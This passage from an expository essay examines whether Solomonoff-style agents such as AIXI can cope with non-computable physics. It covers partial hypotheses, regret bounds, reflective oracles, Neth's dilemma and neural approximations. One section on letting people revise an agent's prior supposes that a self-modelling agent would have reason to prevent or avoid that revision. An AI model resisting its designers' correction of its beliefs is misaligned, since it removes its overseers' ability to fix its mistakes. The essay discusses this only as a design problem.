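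Kosoy has described a partial hypothesis that would suit the aliens' box. Roughly, the hypothesis is that no proof from the standard axioms of mathematics will ever contradict the box's answers. A true halting oracle satisfies this if the axioms are sound. A program can test the hypothesis by listing proofs and comparing them with the answers.

No computable box satisfies the partial hypothesis. If some program produced all the box's answers, the program D from the halting problem could run it on D's own text and do the opposite of the answer. D's behavior would then follow from a finite calculation, so whether D halts could be proved from the axioms, and the proof would contradict the box's answer. An agent that became confident of the partial hypothesis would therefore be confident that the box was a hypercomputer.

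This doesn't conflict with Kosoy's theorem about tests. Some boxes satisfy the condition but give wrong answers about programs whose behaviour the axioms can't settle, so the agent wouldn't know which hypercomputer it had. Kosoy also grants that the agent's confidence would grow extremely slowly.

### What planning for the worst case guarantees

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that chooses an action in each round, makes an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A model M assigns each action a set of possible distributions over observations. The environment can produce any distribution in the set, and a different one each time, depending on everything that has happened so far. They define regret as

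$$T\cdot\max_a\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_\mu[\text{reward}]\;-\;\mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}]$$

in the worst environment that fits the model. The first term is the reward the agent could be sure of over T rounds if it knew that M was true. An agent with low regret for every model on its list will earn, on average, about as much as the most favourable true model guarantees, or more.

For instance, suppose customers bring the agent halting questions that someone will later settle by proof, and it earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer. According to the partial hypothesis about the box, repeating the box's answers earns 1 every time. If this hypothesis is true and on the agent's list, a low-regret agent's average reward approaches 1. The agent doesn't need a hypothesis about the questions that no proof can settle.

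Appel and Kosoy prove that regret grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$ in two special cases, so the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero. One case is a world with finitely many states that resets after a fixed number of steps. Their algorithm for learning the models imitates a prediction market, much as a logical inductor does, but they acknowledge it isn't computationally efficient. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares infra-Bayesian agents with ordinary ones.

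They use partial models because the physical world is far too complex for any agent to describe exactly, not because physics might be non-computable. One of their examples is a household robot that can predict how objects move but not what people will do. But their definition also allows environments that no program could simulate, because it doesn't restrict how the environment picks a distribution from the set.

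This approach weakens the realizability assumption but does not remove it. The model "anything can happen" is true in every world, but it guarantees the agent almost nothing. To do well, the agent needs a true model that is also informative. In a world where the non-computable part affects everything the agent cares about, such a model may not exist.

The guarantee also requires the model to remain true whatever the agent has done before. In the machine example, a model of single days must allow for a breakdown on any day, so it gives the agent no reason to choose maintenance. If each round lasts 30 days, the loss per round is at most 3.8 with maintenance and at least 23.2 without it, and a model can describe this difference. Longer rounds do not help when the damage is permanent.

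A low-regret agent would be more willing than AIXI to try an unfamiliar device. If some model on its list predicts a high reward for using the device, the agent has to test that model, since otherwise its regret would be large if the model were true. This works if a trial loses the agent only a few rounds' reward, which would not be the case for a black hole computer that used up most of its resources.

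We can also read some of the hypotheses behind Solomonoff's prior as partial. In the toy example with four programs, one program printed only 11, which left a probability of 1/6 unassigned. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that researchers sometimes interpret this missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. They argue that it's just as natural to interpret it as total ignorance about what comes next. The probability that the third bit is a 1 would then lie anywhere between 2/3 and 5/6, and a cautious agent would use 2/3 when betting on a 1. On this interpretation, the program that printed only 11 is compatible with a non-computable continuation, though it doesn't help the agent predict one.

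### Worlds that contain equally powerful agents

AIXI's list also omits worlds that contain other AIXI agents. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an endlessly repeated game learn to predict one another if each gives positive probability to the others' actual strategies. Such a prior is said to contain a *grain of truth*. It is hard to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

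*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose a set of strategies contains "cooperate until step t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever" for every t, along with the version that never defects first. If a player believes that the other uses a strategy from this set, its own best response is also in the set. But if the set also includes "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer in the set.

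Leike and colleagues solve the problem with reflective oracles, which can answer questions about the machines that use them. Each player can ask the oracle what the others are likely to do, even while they ask about that player. The oracle's answers are consistent with one another, so this circularity causes no contradiction. The resulting set contains all the computable strategies and the best responses for a wide range of priors.

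*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 2016 paper didn't fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplies one. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players end up close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. In some games, an equilibrium requires the players to randomize. Wyeth and colleagues find it surprising that such equilibria arise, since nothing in Bayesian reasoning requires a player to act at random.

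Bayesian players who don't know the game may never learn it, because they avoid actions they believe to be dangerous. *Thompson sampling* makes players explore. Each player picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its current weight, acts for a while as if it were true, then picks again. Players who all do this also come close to an equilibrium. All these strategies can be limit-computable.

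These results require the players to share the same oracle and the game itself to be computable, and both conditions matter for non-computable physics. Reflective oracles don't help with the aliens' box either, because they can't in general serve as halting oracles, as Leike and colleagues prove.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies the same idea to an agent's beliefs about itself. Its agents treat themselves as part of the world, whereas the existing agent Self-AIXI keeps predictions of its own actions separate from its model of the world.

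### Learning partial rules with a reflective oracle

Reflective oracles also make partial rules easier to learn. Kusum shows that a predictor with such an oracle can't make up for repeated large errors on the predictable bits by doing well on the others.

The proof compares the predictor with a rival that follows a partial rule wherever the rule makes a prediction and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. The two have the same log loss on the bits where the rival copies, so any difference in total loss comes from the bits the rule covers. Machines with the oracle can compute the predictor's forecasts, so the rival is on the predictor's list of hypotheses, and dominance therefore limits the difference. Solomonoff's M has no such rival on its list because its forecasts aren't computable in the same sense as its hypotheses.

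For a 100-bit rule, the predictor's squared errors add up to at most about 35, ignoring a constant that depends on the machine. The best bound Bauwens and Kuznetsov could prove for the ordinary prior was about $10^{68}$.

Kusum's theorem also covers rules that give only probabilities. If the second orb copies the first but gets a random tenth of the digits wrong, the probability the predictor assigns to the copied digit converges to 90%, whatever the first orb emits. Whether this also holds for the ordinary prior is still an open question. *Sleeping Experts in the Reflective Solomonoff Prior* gives related bounds for experts that predict only part of a sequence.

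The predictor is also *calibrated* on every sequence, computable or not. Roughly, this means if it gives probabilities close to 70% infinitely often, about 70% of those predictions come true. A forecaster can be calibrated and still know very little. For example, one that always says 50% is calibrated on the digits of Ω.

### Letting people revise the prior

A designer could also keep Solomonoff's prior and let people replace it if physics turned out to be non-computable. A participant in an online discussion with Dai argued that people choose a prior as a tool for analysing a problem, rather than having one already, and could adopt a broader one if Solomonoff's proved too narrow. The participant conceded that the problem should still worry anyone building an AI. Another participant thought that if people decided to trust something they called a halting oracle, they would want an AI to carry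 out that decision.

Whether the agent would accept a change to its prior depends on how it evaluates its own future behaviour. Suppose a device costs 1 unit and returns 1,000 units if it works. The agent gives it a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, so it expects to lose 0.9 units by buying. People want to give the agent a new prior that would raise the probability to 1 in 100 and make the expected gain 9 units. If the agent foresees that it would then buy the device, it expects, on its current beliefs, to lose 0.9 units because of the change. It therefore has a reason to prevent the change, although its designers may think the change is necessary.

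*From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI can't think of itself as part of its environment. AIXI's formula assumes that it will always choose actions using the same prior, so it has no reason to resist or welcome a revision of that prior. But an agent that includes itself in its model of the world could foresee the revision and try to avoid it.

New evidence might not persuade the agent either, because some program on its list can always explain what it has seen, as with the aliens' box.

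Dai once suggested that the agent could start with a basic language for describing things and, whenever it met something it couldn't describe concisely, extend the language until it could. He left open how the extension should work, and it's also unclear when the agent should attempt one. Coin flips have no concise description in any of these languages, but an agent with only the basic language can't distinguish them from the digits of Ω. It would therefore keep trying to extend its language for every random sequence it met.

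The agent could instead treat people's advice as one of its experts. Suppose the expert "do what the physicists' current theory recommends" starts with a weight of 1/1,000. Over a million rounds, the agent's expected loss would exceed this expert's by at most about 1,900. When the physicists change their theory, the expert's recommendations change too, and the agent doesn't have to accept a new prior. But the agent learns to trust the physicists only through repeated decisions with clear results, which a single huge investment in a black hole computer doesn't provide.

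The designers could also require the agent to accept any revision that people approve. Protection against mistakes would then depend on those people, who could wrongly approve a revision if they were fooled by a clever enough counterfeit of the aliens' box. They could agree on conditions in advance, for example that the box must pass tests like the counting question and that physicists must be able to look inside and explain how it works.

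They could also add the new hypotheses to the old prior instead of replacing it. If the new hypotheses were wrong, this would hardly affect the agent's forecasts, as with the mixture of levels, but the agent could still lose whatever it had paid for the box.

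## Do AI systems that can be built make this assumption?

Nobody can run AIXI, or any other agent that uses Solomonoff's prior exactly. A working agent has to replace the prior with something computable. Any such replacement leaves out hypercomputers and, by Putnam's argument, also leaves the agent unable to learn some sequence that an ordinary program prints.

### Approximations that a program can compute

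The simplest replacement puts limits on the definition of M. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, describe a version that counts only programs of up to L bits, stops each one after s steps and ignores any output beyond n symbols:

$$M_{s,L,n}(x)=\sum_{\substack{\text{length}(p)\le L\\ U^s(p)=x*}}2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

Here $U^s(p)$ is what program p has printed after s steps. Raising the three limits brings the value closer to M(x). But with any fixed limits, the agent assigns probability zero to many strings. There are fewer than $2^{101}$ programs of up to 100 bits, so if L is 100, nearly every string of 200 bits has probability zero. An agent that saw one of those strings would have to divide by zero.

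A better design can give every finite string some probability, but it will still miss many computable patterns in practice. Suppose an ordinary computer runs a cipher that stretches a secret 128-bit key into an extremely long stream of bits. If a program for the cipher takes 10,000 bits, M's total log loss on the stream is at most about 10,128 bits. As far as anyone knows, no predictor that fits on a real computer could do better than guessing, which loses about one bit at every step.

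### Neth's dilemma

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that approximation also undermines a common defence of the prior against the objection that it depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. After ten 0s, a prior based on a natural machine might predict another 0. A prior based on a contrived machine might predict a 1, because on that machine the program for "ten 0s, then 1s forever" is shorter than the program for "0s forever". Defenders reply that such differences disappear as the data accumulate. Critics also object that no program can compute the prior, and defenders reply that programs can approximate it.

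Neth shows that these two replies conflict:

1. Any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other. If we rescale them into ordinary probability distributions, they give probability zero to the same events.
2. By a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, two such priors almost surely come to agree. The largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, however distant, shrinks to zero.
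3. A computable approximation gives probability zero to at least one computable sequence, the one that Putnam's construction builds to defeat it.
4. A different approximation may give that sequence a positive probability, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the two will agree.
5. By a later result of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, the approximation that allows for the sequence must also give some probability to *polarization*, in which the same evidence drives the two towards complete disagreement.

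Two simple forecasters show how polarization happens. Alice treats every bit as the toss of a fair coin. Bob gives half his belief to the fair coin and half to "only 0s, forever". If the data start with twenty 0s, Bob becomes 99.9999% sure that there will never be a 1, while Alice still gives that a probability of zero. Each further 0 widens the gap, and Bob thought from the start that there was a 50% chance that the 0s would never end.

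Designers could accept only approximations that give probability zero to the same events. But all of those approximations would then exclude the same computable sequences in advance, which assumes more about the world than that it is computable.

Someone might also say that M is their real prior and that they use the approximation only to calculate it. Neth replies that a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior. This reply relies on something like the physical Church-Turing thesis, since an agent with a halting oracle could adopt M.

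Neth's argument shows that approximations aren't guaranteed to agree, but it doesn't show that good ones will polarize. The large constants discussed earlier are probably a bigger problem for an agent with limited data, and they affect the exact prior too.

### Training networks on random programs

Developers train a neural network by choosing some data and adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers, called *weights*, until the network predicts the data well. They don't give it a list of hypotheses. Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether training could produce something like Solomonoff's prior.

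The researchers generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each program for up to 1,000 steps and kept up to 256 symbols of its output. They then trained small networks to predict these outputs one symbol at a time, using log loss as the penalty. They did not give the networks the programs.

To minimize its average loss on such data, a network has to make the same predictions as a Bayesian mixture of the programs. With the toy machine that has four programs, four-fifths of the random outputs that start with 11 and continue have a 1 next. The best forecast for a 1 is therefore a probability of 4/5, the same as under the rescaled prior.

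Most random programs do nothing interesting, so the researchers changed the odds of each instruction, which made interesting programs 137 times as common. They proved that, under mild conditions, sampling programs this way still produces a universal prior.

Larger networks made better predictions, and outputs from longer programs were harder to predict. Every type of network had a lower loss than an upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff's method, which the researchers calculated from the programs that generated the data. Transformers, the type of network used in most language models, also became slightly more accurate on 15 tasks they had not trained on, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

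In a separate experiment with simpler random data, the largest transformers matched the best possible predictor on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training, but failed on sequences of 1,024.

Beating the upper limit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the limit is loose and nobody can calculate the true figure. The training data also contained only patterns that a program can produce in 1,000 steps. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot guarantee" that their networks are universal in the way Solomonoff's method is, and Putnam's argument implies that no network could be.

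### Do ordinary networks favour short programs?

In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to large language models. They argue that a network trained to predict the next piece of text across many tasks implicitly learns to compress data, and that this amounts to Bayesian inference about which task it faces. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* describes an ideal version of this learner, with a prior over many possible universal priors. The ideal learner is as uncomputable as Solomonoff's method.

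The experimental evidence is limited. *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) found that small transformers could learn to predict several kinds of data, such as text, images and audio, but, unlike much larger models, were generally poor at predicting kinds they hadn't trained on. *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* reports that an estimate of algorithmic complexity often tracks a network's training progress better than a purely statistical measure does. The paper claims this only for small networks with two-valued weights.

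*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that good compression doesn't show that a network favours short programs. A compressor can exploit statistical regularities, such as common letters and repeated phrases, without looking for programs. For example, a short program can print the digits of π, but an ordinary file compressor finds no pattern in them. This seems right, so we can't infer from a low log loss on text whether a network weights hypotheses as Solomonoff's prior does.

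### Good on average, bad in rare worlds

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study how much harm the remaining gap can do if a network comes close to such a prior. They measure the gap by η, the number of bits by which the network's expected total log loss exceeds that of the exact mixture, on data drawn from the mixture.

The network's extra squared error, averaged over the mixture's worlds by weight, is less than η. But in a single world with weight w, it can be as large as about η/w.

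For example, suppose a world has a weight of about one in a billion and always begins with a particular string, and that the mixture also gives this string a probability of about one in a billion. A network could match the mixture's predictions everywhere except on the million bits after this string, where it gives each bit a 50% chance of being 1. This raises its expected loss by at most about 0.001 bits, because the string almost never appears in the training data. But in the rare world the string always appears, so the network makes a million useless forecasts there.

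Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain how models with excellent average scores can still do badly in unusual situations. It also shows that a network can fail in a computable world that Solomonoff's prior would handle easily.

The theorem can't apply to a real network over an endless run. If the gap stayed finite forever, the network would learn every computable sequence, which no computable predictor can do. The theorem can still apply to runs up to a fixed length.

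Developers can protect a rare but important group of worlds by giving it a larger share of the training data. If they raise its share to 1%, the η/w term averages about 100η across the group, however rare its worlds were before.

### Is Solomonoff's method the right ideal for machine learning?

Solomonoff said that his method could serve as a "gold standard" for systems that learn from data. Sterkenburg notes that some researchers who want to understand deep learning, including Mingard and colleagues, Young and Witbrock, and Wilson, have recently returned to Solomonoff's method.

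He looks most closely at a 2025 paper by Mingard and colleagues. They set a network's weights at random and looked at which function it computed from strings of bits to a yes or a no. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. A function's probability fell roughly as 2 to the power of minus its complexity, which they measured with Lempel-Ziv, a standard compression method. They used this measure as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity and saw a "qualitative similarity" to Solomonoff's method.

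Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but doubts that the comparison adds anything. The experiment shows that certain networks favour functions that are simple as measured by one particular compressor. Researchers still have to work out which kinds of data suit that bias.

He also argues that "approximating Solomonoff's method" is an almost empty description, because it could be applied to any method researchers might have invented. For any computable predictor, someone could design a universal machine that runs only that predictor within some finite limits on time and program length. The predictor then counts as an approximation of the Solomonoff prior for that machine.

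Researchers can't use the ideal to choose a universal machine or to predict which approximations will soon work well. No approximation they run is guaranteed to learn every computable sequence, and that guarantee is what made the ideal attractive. Sterkenburg thinks this leaves little more than the advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and he questions whether that advice required so much mathematics. He would rather have researchers study the assumptions built into each learning method.

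Once researchers have fixed a machine, as the DeepMind group did, "approximation" arguably does mean something, and Li and Teng's η measures how close a network is to the mixture for that machine. But their guarantee can be much weaker for a different machine. If translating between the two machines adds up to 20 bits to a program, their bound on the average error under the second machine's prior multiplies η by as much as $4^{20}$, or about a trillion. A network could therefore be very close to one Solomonoff prior without this guaranteeing much about another, which supports Sterkenburg's view.

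### A language model that discusses halting oracles

A language model can explain why no Turing machine solves the halting problem and discuss whether a black hole computer could. We have to distinguish the program that runs the model, the patterns the model can learn and the statements it can make to decide what this ability shows about its expectations.

The program that runs a language model does arithmetic with the model's weights and uses random numbers to choose each word. A Turing machine with a source of random bits could do the same. The model's computability doesn't imply any particular view of physics, because people can use a computable forecaster on data from any source.

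A language model can learn a more limited range of patterns than M can. Like M, a language model that predicted the aliens' box would give probability zero to the complete endless sequence of correct answers. It would do so whether it described the box as an oracle or as a fraud, so we can't infer from the zero how it would treat the box. Like the limited AI discussed earlier, it could still learn to trust the box if someone checked the answers.

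Any program can print the short sentence "This box is a halting oracle." A language model gives the sentence a probability as the next piece of text, which might be high in a science fiction story and low in a physics paper. Neither figure is the probability that a real box is an oracle. If someone asks the model for that probability, its reply is also text, and it may not match what the model would do if it had to decide whether to buy the box.

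Still, a language model's ability to discuss oracles is useful because the model could recommend building a hypercomputer before receiving any answers from it, as the agents that reason in logic could.

Developers could test whether a model's choices match its statements. They could give it tasks in which a simulated box answers halting questions that people have settled by proof, and charge it for each answer. They could describe the box as an oracle in some trials and as a fast computer in others, and see how much the model pays as the box gives more correct answers. The test would measure how much the model relies on the box, but not what it expects on questions nobody can settle.

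Whether a model treats hypercomputers as possible depends largely on its training text. If most of that text treats them as impossible, the model might turn down the aliens' offer, as Dai's AI did. But its developers could change this by training it on more examples.
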